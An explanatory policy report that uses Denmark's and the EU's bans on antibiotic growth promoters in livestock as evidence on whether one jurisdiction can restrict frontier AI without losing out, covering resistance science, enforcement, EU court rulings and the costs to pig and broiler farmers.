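# Can one jurisdiction restrict frontier AI without losing out? The evidence from livestock antibiotic bans

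## The antibiotic bans and the question they are used to answer

Antibiotic growth promoters are antibiotics that farmers mix in low doses into the feed of healthy animals to make them grow faster or need less feed. They became routine in pig and poultry farming in the second half of the twentieth century. Denmark phased them out between 1995 and the end of 1999, and the European Union (EU) banned the last of them from January 2006. Farmers in competing countries, including the United States, kept using them. The bans were meant to slow the spread of resistance, the ability of bacteria to survive an antibiotic that used to kill them or stop their growth.

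A livestock antibiotic ban is a unilateral restriction when one jurisdiction, or a bloc such as the EU, limits its own producers without waiting for competitors to do the same. Some people now propose unilateral restrictions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The standard objection is that whoever goes first will lose the industry to rivals and end up no safer. European officials had a similar worry about meat, and there are now decades of records on what happened after the bans.

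### What growth promoters do

In the 1940s, a team of researchers looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed discovered by accident that an antibiotic greatly increased chickens' growth. They had given the birds a fermented mash that also contained the antibiotic chlortetracycline. By 1951, according to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*, the US Food and Drug Administration was letting farmers put antibiotics in feed without a vet's prescription.

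Researchers still don't know for certain why the drugs work. Patience and Ramirez (2022), in *Strategic adoption of antibiotic-free pork production*, list several possible explanations. Most involve gut bacteria, because the drugs don't help animals raised germ-free. With fewer bacteria, the animal may keep more of its feed, or its intestinal wall may become thinner and absorb nutrients more easily. The drugs may also hold down low-level infections that would otherwise keep the immune system active, which takes energy. When experimenters activated the immune systems of young pigs with a fragment of bacterial cell wall, the energy the pigs needed to maintain themselves rose by 23.3% and their growth slowed by 18.3%.

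If antibiotics speed growth largely by controlling infection, they should help young animals most, and they do. Patience and Ramirez cite a summary of 453 trials on pigs in the weeks after weaning, in which antibiotics in the feed raised daily weight gain by 16.4% on average and feed efficiency by 6.9%. Across 443 trials covering the later growing and fattening period, the gains were only 4.2% and 2.2%. Farmers call the younger pigs weaners (from weaning until they reach about 30 to 35 kg) and the older ones, being fattened for slaughter, finishers. This distinction matters for almost everything that followed in Denmark.

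Those averages rely heavily on old trials. The response to the drugs shrank between 1950 and 2005, especially in older pigs. There is no agreement on why, but better housing, hygiene, nutrition and breeding are the likely explanations. *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* puts the early productivity gains anywhere from 1% to double digits, and the gain on a well-run modern farm at little or nothing. Under a ban, a farmer loses whatever benefit the drugs were still providing on that farm at the time, so the older studies were a poor guide to what Denmark stood to lose.

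Nearly all Danish farms with pigs or broilers (chickens raised for meat) nonetheless used growth promoters, according to *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*. The World Health Organization's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003) presents the findings of an expert panel that reviewed the Danish experience in 2002. The panel thought it likely that most pigs and broilers on conventional farms ate growth promoters for most of their lives. In 1994, the peak year, Danish animals received about 206 tonnes of antimicrobials, of which some 116 tonnes were growth promoters. The rest was for therapeutic use, which means treating disease, usually on a vet's prescription.

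### How resistance gets from the feed trough to people

A low dose of antibiotic holds back the susceptible bacteria in an animal's gut and leaves more room for any that carry a resistance gene. If every animal in the barn gets that dose for months, the resistant strains become common. Bacteria can also transfer resistance genes directly to one another (Hoelzer, Wong and colleagues, 2017, *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks*), so a harmless gut bacterium from a pig can in principle pass its resistance to one that makes people ill.

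Using an antibiotic on farms can lead to resistance to a different antibiotic used in hospitals, because bacteria that survive one antibiotic often survive its chemical relatives too. This is called cross-resistance. Three of the growth promoters in Danish feed had such a relative in human medicine: avoparcin is related to vancomycin, virginiamycin to the combination quinupristin-dalfopristin, and tylosin to erythromycin.

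Avoparcin prompted the Danish bans. *Enterococcus faecium* is a gut bacterium that can cause serious infections in hospital patients, and by the 1990s a growing number of these infections responded only to vancomycin. In *Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance*, Wegener, Aarestrup and colleagues (1999) report that in 1994 Danish doctors used 24 kg of vancomycin while Danish farmers used 24,000 kg of avoparcin. They found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in 8 of 12 pig herds given avoparcin in their feed, compared with 2 of 10 herds without it. On broiler farms, they found resistant bacteria in 11 of 12 samples where avoparcin was used and 2 of 12 where it was not.

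The evidence that these bacteria reach people is more limited, but it suggests that they do. In two Dutch nursing homes, 6 of 62 residents who ate meat carried the resistant strain and none of 42 vegetarians did. When people swallowed a resistant strain from animals in an experiment, it lived in their guts for at least three weeks.

The evidence is weakest for the last link, from carrying resistant bacteria to falling ill with them. The United States never approved avoparcin, yet its hospitals had more trouble with vancomycin-resistant infections than European hospitals did. Smith, Dushoff and Morris (2005), in *Agricultural Antibiotics and Human Health*, attribute this to American hospitals' much heavier use of vancomycin. Outside hospitals, however, fewer than 1% of Americans carried the resistant bacteria in the late 1990s, compared with 2% to 12% of people in European studies. They argue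 that avoparcin led many people in Europe to carry resistant bacteria, and that tracing any particular hospital infection back to a farm is practically impossible. The governments that banned the drugs were therefore acting on a plausible hazard whose size nobody could measure.

### The bans, 1969 to 2006

Proposals to restrict growth promoters predate the Danish bans. In 1969 the Swann committee, appointed by the British government, recommended that farmers stop using penicillin and tetracyclines for growth and use only antibiotics with no medical importance for that purpose. Its report influenced the first European limits, according to *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production*. But *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic regulation in West Germany, concludes that the British reforms reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance.

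Sweden was the first country to ban all growth promoters, and it did so at its farmers' request. *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* describes how the Federation of Swedish Farmers asked for a total ban in 1984, after a long public debate about routine drug use. Denmark phased them out one drug at a time, partly by law and partly through the industry's own decisions. The process also involved taxes, court cases and a national monitoring programme.

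The EU mostly acted after Denmark, though its 1999 bans removed several drugs from feed a few months before Danish farmers stopped giving growth promoters to weaners. When the EU considered banning avoparcin, its scientific advisers said that the Danish and German reports raised serious questions but did not establish cause and effect. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 97/6/EC* (1997) banned the drug anyway, as an interim precaution, because the Commission could not rule out the risk. Banning the next four drugs was a bigger step, because they made up about 80% of the market, according to Farmers Weekly's *Four antibiotics seem set to be banned soon* (1998). The final ban covered even drugs with no counterpart in human medicine, according to a Commission press release reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Ban on antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed enters into effect*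 (2006). It did not cover coccidiostats, which protect poultry against a gut parasite.

| Date | Where | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | United Kingdom | Swann committee advises against penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters | *Toxic confusion* |
| 1986 | Sweden | Ban on all growth promoters | *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* |
| May 1995 | Denmark | Ban on avoparcin | WHO |
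| April 1997 | EU | Deadline for member states to ban avoparcin | European Commission |
| January 1998 | Denmark | Ban on virginiamycin | WHO |
| February 1998 | Denmark | Voluntary stop for cattle, broilers and finishers | WHO |
| July 1999 | EU | Ban on tylosin, spiramycin, bacitracin and virginiamycin | WHO |
| September 1999 | EU | Ban on olaquindox and carbadox, over risks to workers who handle them | WHO |
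| December 1999 | Denmark | Voluntary stop for weaners | WHO |
| January 2006 | EU | Ban on the last four growth promoters | Times Higher Education |

### The claim that limiting AI alone loses the race

Before the final ban took effect, officials in Brussels thought it could have a "massive effect" on producers. Just Food's *EU commission considers alternatives to antibiotics ahead of ban* reported that they wanted substitutes for the drugs so that farmers could stay competitive with overseas suppliers. The same worry about competitiveness dominates the argument about AI, where people express it more strongly.

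The argument that a jurisdiction loses out by restricting AI surfaced in the United States in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the country would lose an AI arms race to China. The measure did not become law, but the reasoning behind it is widespread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), collects examples. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

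The claim is that a limit slows the developers who have to obey it while developers elsewhere carry on. Because AI matters to both economic and military power, the argument goes, falling behind would harm the country and might be irreversible. The dangerous systems would still get built, by developers the country has no control over. This last step makes the argument especially forceful, because it implies that the country would accept the harm without becoming any safer.

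One reply is that the rivals are more restricted than the claim assumes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, dispute the view that domestic regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament". They note that China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021 and on generative AI since 2023. A company there must pass a security assessment and file its model with the regulator before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had gone through that process by the end of 2025. They also point out that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying an American chip better than the domestic ones, which a country that put speed above everything else would be unlikely to do. This second point is less convincing, because a government that expects a long race has good reason to build up its own chip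 industry first.

The other reply is that rules cost less than their opponents say, and that the lead they supposedly endanger would not last anyway. Abiri cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safeguards for such a short-lived advantage. On cost, he draws heavily on research into environmental regulation, whose effects on competitiveness have generally been small.

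These replies work well against the broad claim that any rule at all gives up the lead, but much less well against the narrow one. China's filing system checks models before release but does not stop anyone from building a more capable one. A limit on capability itself, or a long halt, would be a different sort of burden, and we can infer little about its effects from the fact that AI development has coexisted with filing requirements. Abiri's point that leads are short-lived also implies a risk, because if rivals can close a gap within months, a country that stops can fall behind within months. How much a country would lose, and in what form, are empirical questions, and the AI debate has little direct evidence on either.

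### Why anyone looks to history for an answer

Nobody can run a trial in which half the world limits frontier AI and the other half does not. Many of the confident forecasts come from companies and governments with a stake in the outcome. That leaves past cases in which someone gave up a useful technology, which are more common than most people assume.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has made this argument at length. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The ten-gigaton bomb designed by the physicist Edward Teller was never built. Maas thinks such cases are easy to miss because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, and easy to explain away because people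 later assume the technology would never have worked. He concludes that observers should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint in future.

He does not argue that restraint on AI would be easy, or even wise, and in many of his cases the motive was cost or bureaucratic infighting more than safety. Restraint came more easily when a technology took long to develop, had uncertain benefits, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution. AI has few of those features. A list like his shows that restraint happens, but it cannot show how often without a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to hold back. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for two decades.

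Most of Maas's examples are also state projects that had no customers. Growth promoters, by contrast, were profitable, nearly every producer used them, and the meat was sold on an international market where competitors still had the advantage of using them. In those respects the livestock bans are closer to what a country would face if it restricted AI on its own, and officials and researchers measured the results unusually well. But a feed additive is very different from a technology that may speed up its own development, so each point of the comparison has to be justified separately.

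### Four tests

Four questions apply to both cases.

1. What did the restriction cost producers? For a pig farmer the cost comes as slower growth, extra feed, dead piglets and vet's bills. For an AI developer it would come as later or weaker models.

2. Did they keep their markets? Even a small rise in costs can matter if buyers switch to suppliers who never faced it, and the EU began to hold imported meat to the same standard only in 2026. The movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction is called leakage. A restriction counts as survivable here if the sector's output and market position stay within a few percent of what they would have been without it.

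3. Did the hazard fall? Lower use of the drugs is not enough to establish this, since Hoelzer and colleagues warn that resistance does not always recede once the drug is gone. With AI the difficulty is greater, because much of the danger to a country could come from models that other countries build.

4. Did others follow? Resistant bacteria cross borders in people and in food, and an AI model that anyone can download crosses them in minutes. If other countries adopt the same limit within a few years, the one that went first has paid a temporary price for a wider reduction in risk. If they never do, it goes on paying, and it stays exposed to whatever the others produce.

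## How the bans were introduced and enforced

The EU decided which additives farmers anywhere in the bloc could put in feed, so Denmark could not simply outlaw growth promoters. A member state could depart from the EU list only through a safeguard clause, quoted in *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002). The clause let a government with new information temporarily suspend an additive on its own territory, but it had to give detailed grounds and immediately inform the Commission and the other members. The Danish government therefore suspended single drugs where it had evidence, taxed the others, and relied on farmers to give up those it could not prohibit.

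### Vets' profits and the first two drugs

The earliest measure, in 1994, limited the profit Danish vets could make on the drugs they prescribed, and did not restrict growth promoters. Vets sold these drugs themselves, so they earned more when animals received more antibiotics. Recorded therapeutic use fell from about 90 tonnes in 1994 to 48 tonnes in 1996, according to WHO, although the two figures come from different reporting systems. The limit also mattered after growth promoters were no longer used, because vets with large sales margins would have had a reason to prescribe replacements freely.

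The government banned two drugs outright, avoparcin and virginiamycin. Its case against virginiamycin was weaker, because Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs, called streptogramins. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health, but it was concerned that doctors might need streptogramins later and find that bacteria from farms were already resistant to them.

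In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify the ban, and that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

Denmark was also trying to persuade the rest of the EU to follow. That October it presented EU farm ministers with a paper on antibiotic resistance, after a conference of chief medical officers in Copenhagen, according to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament.

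### The producers' decision

Most of the drugs fell out of use because farmers agreed to give them up. In early 1998 the Danish Bacon and Meat Council, which represented over 95% of Danish pig producers, agreed to phase them out because of public concern about resistance (Vigre, Larsen and colleagues, 2007, *The effect of discontinued use of antimicrobial growth promoters*).

The Danish pig industry could enforce a voluntary decision because Denmark's roughly 13,500 pig farmers sent 95% of their pigs to two slaughterhouse companies, which the farmers owned. Farmers who wanted to keep using the antibiotics had few other places to sell. The WHO panel thought Denmark might be one of the few countries whose industry could manage a nationwide voluntary stop on this scale, and that others might need more time and some regulation.

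Accounts differ on when farmers stopped giving growth promoters to finishing pigs. WHO gives February 1998, a member of parliament gave 1 April, and Vigre and colleagues give the end of the year. Sales of tylosin, the main growth promoter for older pigs, fell from 68 tonnes in 1996 to 13 tonnes in 1998, which fits the earlier dates better.

### The tax

The farmers made their decision while a tax bill was pending in the Danish parliament. The government had introduced it that December. The bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om afgift af antibiotika og vækstfremmere anvendt i foderstoffer* (1997), proposed a tax of about 1 krone per gram on most growth promoters, with higher rates for drugs used at lower doses, so that any of them would add about 2.5 kroner to the cost of raising a weaner. The government expected that many farmers would no longer find the drugs worth giving to finishers.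 It forecast that total use would fall to about a third, but called the forecast very uncertain.

The bill made evasion difficult. Manufacturers and importers of the drugs paid the tax, which also covered foreign feed containing them, so farmers could not avoid it by buying feed across the German border. Feed importers without a manufacturer's declaration of the drug content owed 5 kroner per kilogram of complete feed, roughly a hundred times the tax on a normal dose. Officials could inspect businesses without a court order, and deliberate evasion carried up to two years in prison. Drugs for export were exempt, and the tax did not apply to imported meat.

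A different account of the tax, better known abroad, appeared in the American farm-economics magazine Choices (2003). It reported that farmers had to pay $2 a head on finishing pigs given growth promoters or agree to stop using them, and that most stopped. Danish experts reportedly set the sum to match what the drugs were worth to a farmer.

The final law, the Danish parliament's *Lov om afgift af antibiotika og vækstfremmere anvendt i foderstoffer*, taxes each gram of drug, whichever animal eats it, and contains no charge per head. At the doses that Vigre and colleagues report for older pigs, the tax comes to about 5 kroner per finisher, or less than a dollar. The law took effect on 1 September 1998, months after most finishers had come off the drugs. The $2 figure comes from a research visit to Denmark in 2002 and may describe some other penalty.

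On either figure, the tax removed most of the reason to use the drugs in finishers. Hayes, Jensen and Backstrom calculated in *Analysis of a More Restricted Antimicrobial Access Policy in Pork Production* that the drugs saved at most $1 of feed per animal, and concluded that $2 was too high an estimate of their value.

It is harder to say how much the threat of the tax influenced the farmers' decision. The finisher stop came about two months after the government tabled the tax bill, which suggests that the threat played a part. But the farmers may have made their promise before then. In October 1998, three members of a left-wing party put forward Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om foderstoffer* (1998), a bill to ban every antibiotic feed additive. In the parliamentary debate, Karsten Nonbo of the liberal party Venstre said that farmers had declared more than a year earlier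 that they intended to phase out growth promoters, and asked why parliament should force them now. Nonbo was defending the farmers, so his account is not neutral. Another speaker objected that a full ban would break EU rules and that Denmark would do better to persuade the other member states.

### Finishers first, weaners later

The industry stopped giving growth promoters to finishers almost two years before it stopped giving them to weaners. Finishers accounted for about 60% of the growth promoters that Danish pigs consumed, according to the tax bill, yet they gained the least from them. *Choices* put the first step at 80% of the benefits for 20% of the costs, and the second at 20% of the benefits for 80% of the costs. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it matches what farmers reported, which was few health problems in finishers and severe ones in weaners on some farms.

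Broiler farmers all stopped using growth promoters at once. The poultry industry feared outbreaks of necrotic enteritis, a bacterial gut disease that growth promoters had helped to suppress. Farmers learned to recognise the signs early, and a fund was available to compensate them for losses. In the first year, vets diagnosed the disease in 25 of 1,700 flocks, up from one or two a year previously. The compensation gave farmers a strong reason to report cases, but they drew only 15% of the money.

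Part of the explanation is that the birds kept eating another kind of antimicrobial, ionophores. These are coccidiostats, which the bans did not cover. They control a parasite that makes necrotic enteritis more likely, and they may also suppress the bacterium that causes it. Danish broiler farmers considered ionophores indispensable. Two of these drugs, monensin and salinomycin, had also been sold as growth promoters, and the tax law listed both. The Danish restriction thus depended on why a farmer used a drug, so a drug with a second, permitted purpose could stay in the feed.

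In 1997, before most of the drugs were withdrawn, the food ministry also funded a four-year research programme on the effects of stopping their use and on possible alternatives. Researchers looked at hygiene, breeding for disease resistance, vaccines and feed. Organic acids and fermented liquid feed showed some promise in pigs, while probiotics and plant extracts were less encouraging. Keeping pigs in batches and cleaning the building between batches looked useful against gut disease. But when the stop on using the drugs in weaned pigs took effect, there was no vaccine against their gut infections, and the WHO panel found in 2002 that diarrhoea after weaning remained a problem.

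### Monitoring and the yellow card

The food and health ministries founded DANMAP, the national monitoring programme, in 1995. Its staff test bacteria from animals, food and people for resistance and collect figures on antibiotic use. Denmark was the first country to monitor both nationally across the food chain, according to the National Food Institute's *International frontrunner in the fight against resistance*. Because drug companies reported their sales of growth promoters to DANMAP, the government could check whether farmers were keeping their promise. Recorded sales in 2002 were 15 kg, which went to a feed mill that exported its products and to a farm near the border.

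However, measuring antibiotic use by the weight sold can mislead. A vet treating a pig needs 25 mg of chlortetracycline per kilogram of body weight each day but only 4 mg of tylosin, so switching from chlortetracycline to tylosin cuts the tonnage by more than four-fifths even if just as many animals are treated. VetStat, a database that DANMAP launched in 2000, solves this by recording prescriptions. Pharmacies, vets and feed mills report each drug and the species and age group it is for, so officials can count daily doses.

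VetStat's records are nearly complete because a Danish farmer can legally obtain antibiotics only from a vet or on a vet's prescription. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Assessment of Veterinary Medicinal Products in Denmark* adds that livestock may receive them only to treat a diagnosed infection. Without such a rule, farmers could have kept feeding animals the same drugs and called it prevention. VetStat also shows which vet prescribed what, and Hayes and colleagues report that the authorities could use this to control vets' practice. Its main weakness for judging the ban is that it began after the last growth promoters had gone out of use, so there are no equivalent national records for earlier years.

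Antibiotic use rose again after the ban, partly because farmers were raising more pigs. In 2010 the Danish Veterinary and Food Administration responded with the "yellow card", a more selective limit that VetStat made possible. The National Academy of Medicine's *Interventions Aimed at Reducing Antimicrobial Usage and Resistance in Production Animals* describes it as a set of national thresholds aimed at pig farmers who use large amounts of antibiotics. A farmer who exceeds the threshold gets a warning and must reduce use or face closer supervision.

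### How the EU acted without proof

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it was allowed to keep its own stricter rules on livestock antibiotics until the end of 1998. The EU had to decide by then what to do about those rules. On 17 December 1998, the Council, in which the member governments vote, banned virginiamycin and three other drugs, against the scientific committee's advice on virginiamycin.

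Two manufacturers asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, to annul the ban (*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, T-13/99, and *Alpharma v Council*, T-70/99). Pfizer Animal Health was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in Europe. Spanish pig farmers supported Pfizer, while Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom supported the Council.

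The companies first asked for the ban to be suspended until the court had ruled. The court's president refused on 30 June 1999, the day before the deadline for ending sales. According to the press release from the Court of First Instance (1999), the companies had not shown that the ban would close their factories, partly because they could still sell the drugs outside the EU. The prospect of the restricted activity continuing elsewhere, which opponents of unilateral restrictions often raise as an objection, therefore helped keep this ban in force.

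In the main case, the companies argued that the EU had demanded "zero risk" and had acted from political expediency, not science, according to the court's summary in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). They also argued that resistance would do little harm even if it did reach people, because Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, newer antibiotics could replace any that failed, and the resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems.

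The Court of First Instance rejected both claims on 11 September 2002. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) held that public authorities may act before a risk is proven to be real and serious, but not on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, and experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as circumstances allow. Experts estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and political authorities decide how much risk society should accept. The authorities may overrule their scientific advisers, but must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

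In assessing the size of the harm, the judges accepted that resistance is almost irreversible and that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from. The EU was therefore entitled to protect drugs that doctors seldom used. It could also act to protect especially vulnerable patients.

These rulings established that the Council was entitled to act, but did not settle whether it was right. The judges looked only for manifest errors and declined to choose between the rival scientific views. They were also lenient about procedure, holding that the EU needed an opinion from its scientific committee except in exceptional circumstances, but then excusing the lack of a proper one on both the rat study and bacitracin zinc. Segnana notes the leniency but defends the approach, arguing that scientists do not answer to voters and should not decide which risks a society accepts.

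### How far Denmark acted alone

The EU would have ended most growth promoter use in Danish weaners even if Denmark had not. According to WHO's sales figures, olaquindox and carbadox made up 78% by weight of the growth promoters sold in Denmark in 1999, when only weaners still received them. The EU banned both that September to protect workers, not because of resistance. Adding tylosin and bacitracin, which the EU had banned in July, raises the share to 94%. On 59 of the 68 farms that Vigre and colleagues studied, the last growth promoter given to younger pigs was one of these drugs.

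Danish farmers therefore gave up most of their weaner drugs at the same time as their German and Dutch competitors. Unlike them, they also gave up the option of switching to the few drugs that remained legal in the EU until 2006, such as avilamycin. The WHO panel doubted that these drugs would have done much against diarrhoea after weaning. Denmark did move first in finishers, but only about a year and a half before the EU banned tylosin. Danish farmers were at a disadvantage against competitors outside Europe throughout, but from 1999 the rest of the EU shared most of that disadvantage.

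The Danish case is also limited as evidence about other unilateral restrictions because the producers consented. Danish farmers chose when to stop using the antibiotics and could have backed out if the finisher stage had gone badly. An industry that agrees to a restriction has probably judged that it can bear the cost, so the Danish results may understate what the same rule would cost an industry that had resisted it. The EU-wide bans are a better test of compulsory restrictions because they also bound farmers who had never volunteered.

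## What the ban cost farmers

The WHO panel had unusually detailed records. About 1,500 pig producers, or 11% of the Danish total, sent monthly production figures to the industry's National Committee for Pig Production, and the panel compared the figures from before and after farmers gave up growth promoters. For broilers, it had data on 6,815 flocks from 237 farms. It had no comparison group of farms that kept using the drugs, because nearly every Danish farm stopped at about the same time. The pig farmers had also chosen to join the recording scheme, and farmers who keep careful records probably run better farms than average.

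### Pigs and chickens before and after

Newly weaned pigs did worse without the drugs. WHO reports that between 1995–1998 and 1999–2001, the share that died rose from 2.9% to 3.5%, and average daily weight gain fell from 422 to 411 grams. The pigs took 2.7 days longer to reach 30 kg, and each one took 1% to 2% more feed to produce. The main problem was diarrhoea after weaning. In a study of 150 farms, farmers treated it about 0.4 times per pig per month in the six months before they stopped using the drugs, and about once per pig per month in the six months after.

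The loss was larger at first. In WHO's records, daily gain dropped to 407 grams in 1999 and recovered to 415 by 2001. *Tackling Antimicrobial Use and Resistance in Pig Production* (2019), published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Danish food ministry, dates the low point slightly later. It reports that between October 1999 and October 2000, mortality rose from 3.2% to 3.8% and daily gain fell from 422 to 403 grams, or 4.5%. Growth then recovered. Mortality kept rising for some years, but by then a new wasting disease was spreading through Danish herds, and mortality fell back to about 3% after vaccines against the virus that caused it became available.

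The panel found no clear effect among finishers. Their mortality rose from 3.1% to 3.5% and their daily weight gain rose by 6%, but both changes continued trends that had begun before the ban. The feed they needed per kilogram of growth barely changed.

Broilers grew as well as before but needed slightly more feed. *The effect of discontinuing the use of antimicrobial growth promoters* (2001), by Emborg and colleagues, analysed the 6,815 flocks with a statistical model that allowed for similarities between related flocks. It found no change in deaths or in the weight of chicken produced per square metre. The birds needed an extra 0.016 kg of feed per kilogram of weight, an increase of 0.9%. A simple comparison of averages before and after gives an increase of 0.04 kg, or 2.3%.

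The savings on growth promoters almost exactly covered the cost of the extra feed if the lower figure is right, but only about two-fifths of it if the higher one is. The lower figure is more reliable because it adjusts for other differences between flocks. But neither calculation can fully separate the effect of the ban from that of other changes in the birds' diet. Feed companies were adding whole wheat and enzymes to make up for the missing drugs, and the industry stopped using meat and bone meal at about the same time.

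### The cost per pig

Finn Udesen of the National Committee for Pig Production converted the pig losses into money, and WHO used his estimate.

| Loss | Calculation | Kroner per pig |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths | 0.6% of pigs, at 425 kroner each | 2.55 |
| Slower growth | 1.6 days at 1.10 kroner a day | 1.75 |
| Extra medicine | 53 million kroner, shared among all pigs produced | 2.25 |
| Extra work | 30 seconds at 145 kroner an hour | 1.20 |
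| Total | | 7.75 |

The total loss was about €1.04 per pig. A sow produced 20 pigs a year, so this came to 155 kroner per sow, or 1.05% of the 14,832 kroner it cost to keep her and raise her pigs. Farmers also spent nearly 1 krone per pig on organic acids for the feed, but they saved about as much by no longer buying growth promoters.

Some of these entries are debatable. The 1.6 days is the estimated delay in reaching 100 kg, which is close to slaughter weight. Using the 2.7-day delay in reaching 30 kg instead would add about 1.2 kroner. The panel thought the two figures might be rough estimates of the same delay, or that older pigs might catch up on some of the lost growth. The table also has no separate line for the extra feed that weaners needed. When economists raised and lowered Udesen's estimate by a quarter, the estimated increase in production costs ranged from 0.8% to 1.3%.

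A 1% increase in costs reduces a farmer's profit by more than 1%. In 1999, the gross margin (income minus variable costs) was 103 kroner on a weaner and 51 kroner on a slaughter pig. A farm that raised its own pigs from birth to slaughter earned about 154 kroner on each before fixed costs, and a loss of 7.75 kroner was 5% of that. By 2001 the combined margin had risen to 414 kroner, and the same loss was less than 2% of it. The price of pork had fallen by about a third between 1997 and 1999 and then recovered. Farmers were lucky that prices began to rise just as they stopped giving growth promoters to weaners, which was the expensive step.

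The economists also put the cost into a model of the whole Danish economy. It projected that pig production would grow by 30.5% between 1995 and 2010 without the ban and by 28.7% with it, which would leave production about 1.4% lower in 2010. WHO describes the 1.4% as "per annum", but it is the total difference after fifteen years. The model also projected that the ban would lower Danish national income by 0.03%. Because these projections are based on the 7.75 kroner figure, they are not an independent check on it.

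### Why trials predicted a bigger loss

When Danish farms stopped giving young pigs growth promoters, the pigs' growth slowed by 2.6%. It should have slowed by nearly 10%, based on five controlled experiments by the National Committee for Pig Production in which young pigs given the drugs grew 10.8% faster on average than pigs without them.

Old trials overstate the loss from a ban, because the drugs' benefit shrank as farms improved. *The Economic Costs of Withdrawing Antimicrobial Growth Promoters from the Livestock Sector* (Laxminarayan, Van Boeckel and Teillant, 2015) cites a 1973 analysis of 4,890 pigs, in which the antibiotic tylosin increased growth less where untreated pigs grew faster. In a large American trial published in 2002, growth promoters made young pigs grow 5% faster but had no effect on older pigs being fattened for slaughter.

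Recent trials and the Danish records both show that removing growth promoters had little effect on broilers. When an American producer removed them from feed in a trial with seven million birds, the birds' weight fell and their feed needs rose, each by less than 1%. A later calculation from the same data showed that the drugs had cost about a cent per chicken more than they earned.

However, outdated evidence cannot explain the gap for Danish pigs, because the Danish experiments were recent when the panel met in 2002. The gap puzzled the panel too, because it had expected pigs on research farms to be healthier than those on ordinary farms, and so to benefit less from the drugs. But it had no details of the animals' health.

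A more likely explanation is that the farmers adapted. Experiments change only the drug, so they measure what it is worth to a farm that changes nothing else. Danish farmers treated more sick pigs with antibiotics and added organic acids to feed. According to *Choices*, they also restricted piglets' feed for the first two weeks after weaning. Many probably improved hygiene or weaned their pigs at a heavier weight. Some switched to keeping pigs in batches, with a clean building for each batch.

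If adaptation accounts for much of the gap, the cost of the ban includes the cost of adapting. Udesen's estimate includes the medicine and some labour, and the cost of organic acids roughly offsets the savings on growth promoters. Nobody studied how many farms changed their buildings or routines because of the ban, or how much they spent on those changes.

American farm surveys also suggest that doing without the drugs has a cost that doesn't show up in production figures. Laxminarayan and colleagues report that, among farms fattening pigs, those using growth promoters produced 1% more than similar farms that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Broiler farms showed no significant difference in output. But chicken companies paid growers who did without the drugs 2.1% more, which may mean that the growers' methods were more expensive or that the meat sold at a premium. Farmers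 in these surveys had chosen whether to use the drugs, and those who did without them probably needed them least, so a ban could cost the others more.

### The longer record

*Changes in the use of antimicrobials and the effects on productivity* (2010), by Aarestrup and colleagues, followed Danish pig farming from 1992 to 2008. Production rose from 18.4 million to 27.1 million pigs a year. (The online abstract misprints the second figure as 271 million; Laxminarayan and colleagues report the increase as 47%.) The average sow raised 25 pigs for slaughter in 2007, up from 21 in 1992. Weaners and finishers both grew faster in 2008 than in 1992, and about the same share died. Aarestrup and colleagues concluded that the ban had not harmed productivity in the long run.

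This is good evidence against a lasting decline, but it doesn't show that the ban cost farmers nothing. Breeding, feed and housing were improving throughout, and sixteen years of improvement can easily hide a one-time loss of 1% or 2%. Aarestrup and colleagues analysed the trends before and after the ban separately, which would help to reveal a lasting slowdown in progress, but a small drop followed by progress at the old rate is harder to detect.

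WHO dealt with this problem by estimating what would have happened without the ban. Pigs took 173.9 days to reach 100 kg in 1997 and 171.5 days in 2001, so they grew faster after the ban. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have needed only 169.9 days. The difference is the 1.6 days in Udesen's calculation, a loss of 0.9%. This method is better than comparing two years, but it assumes that growth would have kept improving at the same pace, and a slightly different trend would noticeably change the answer.

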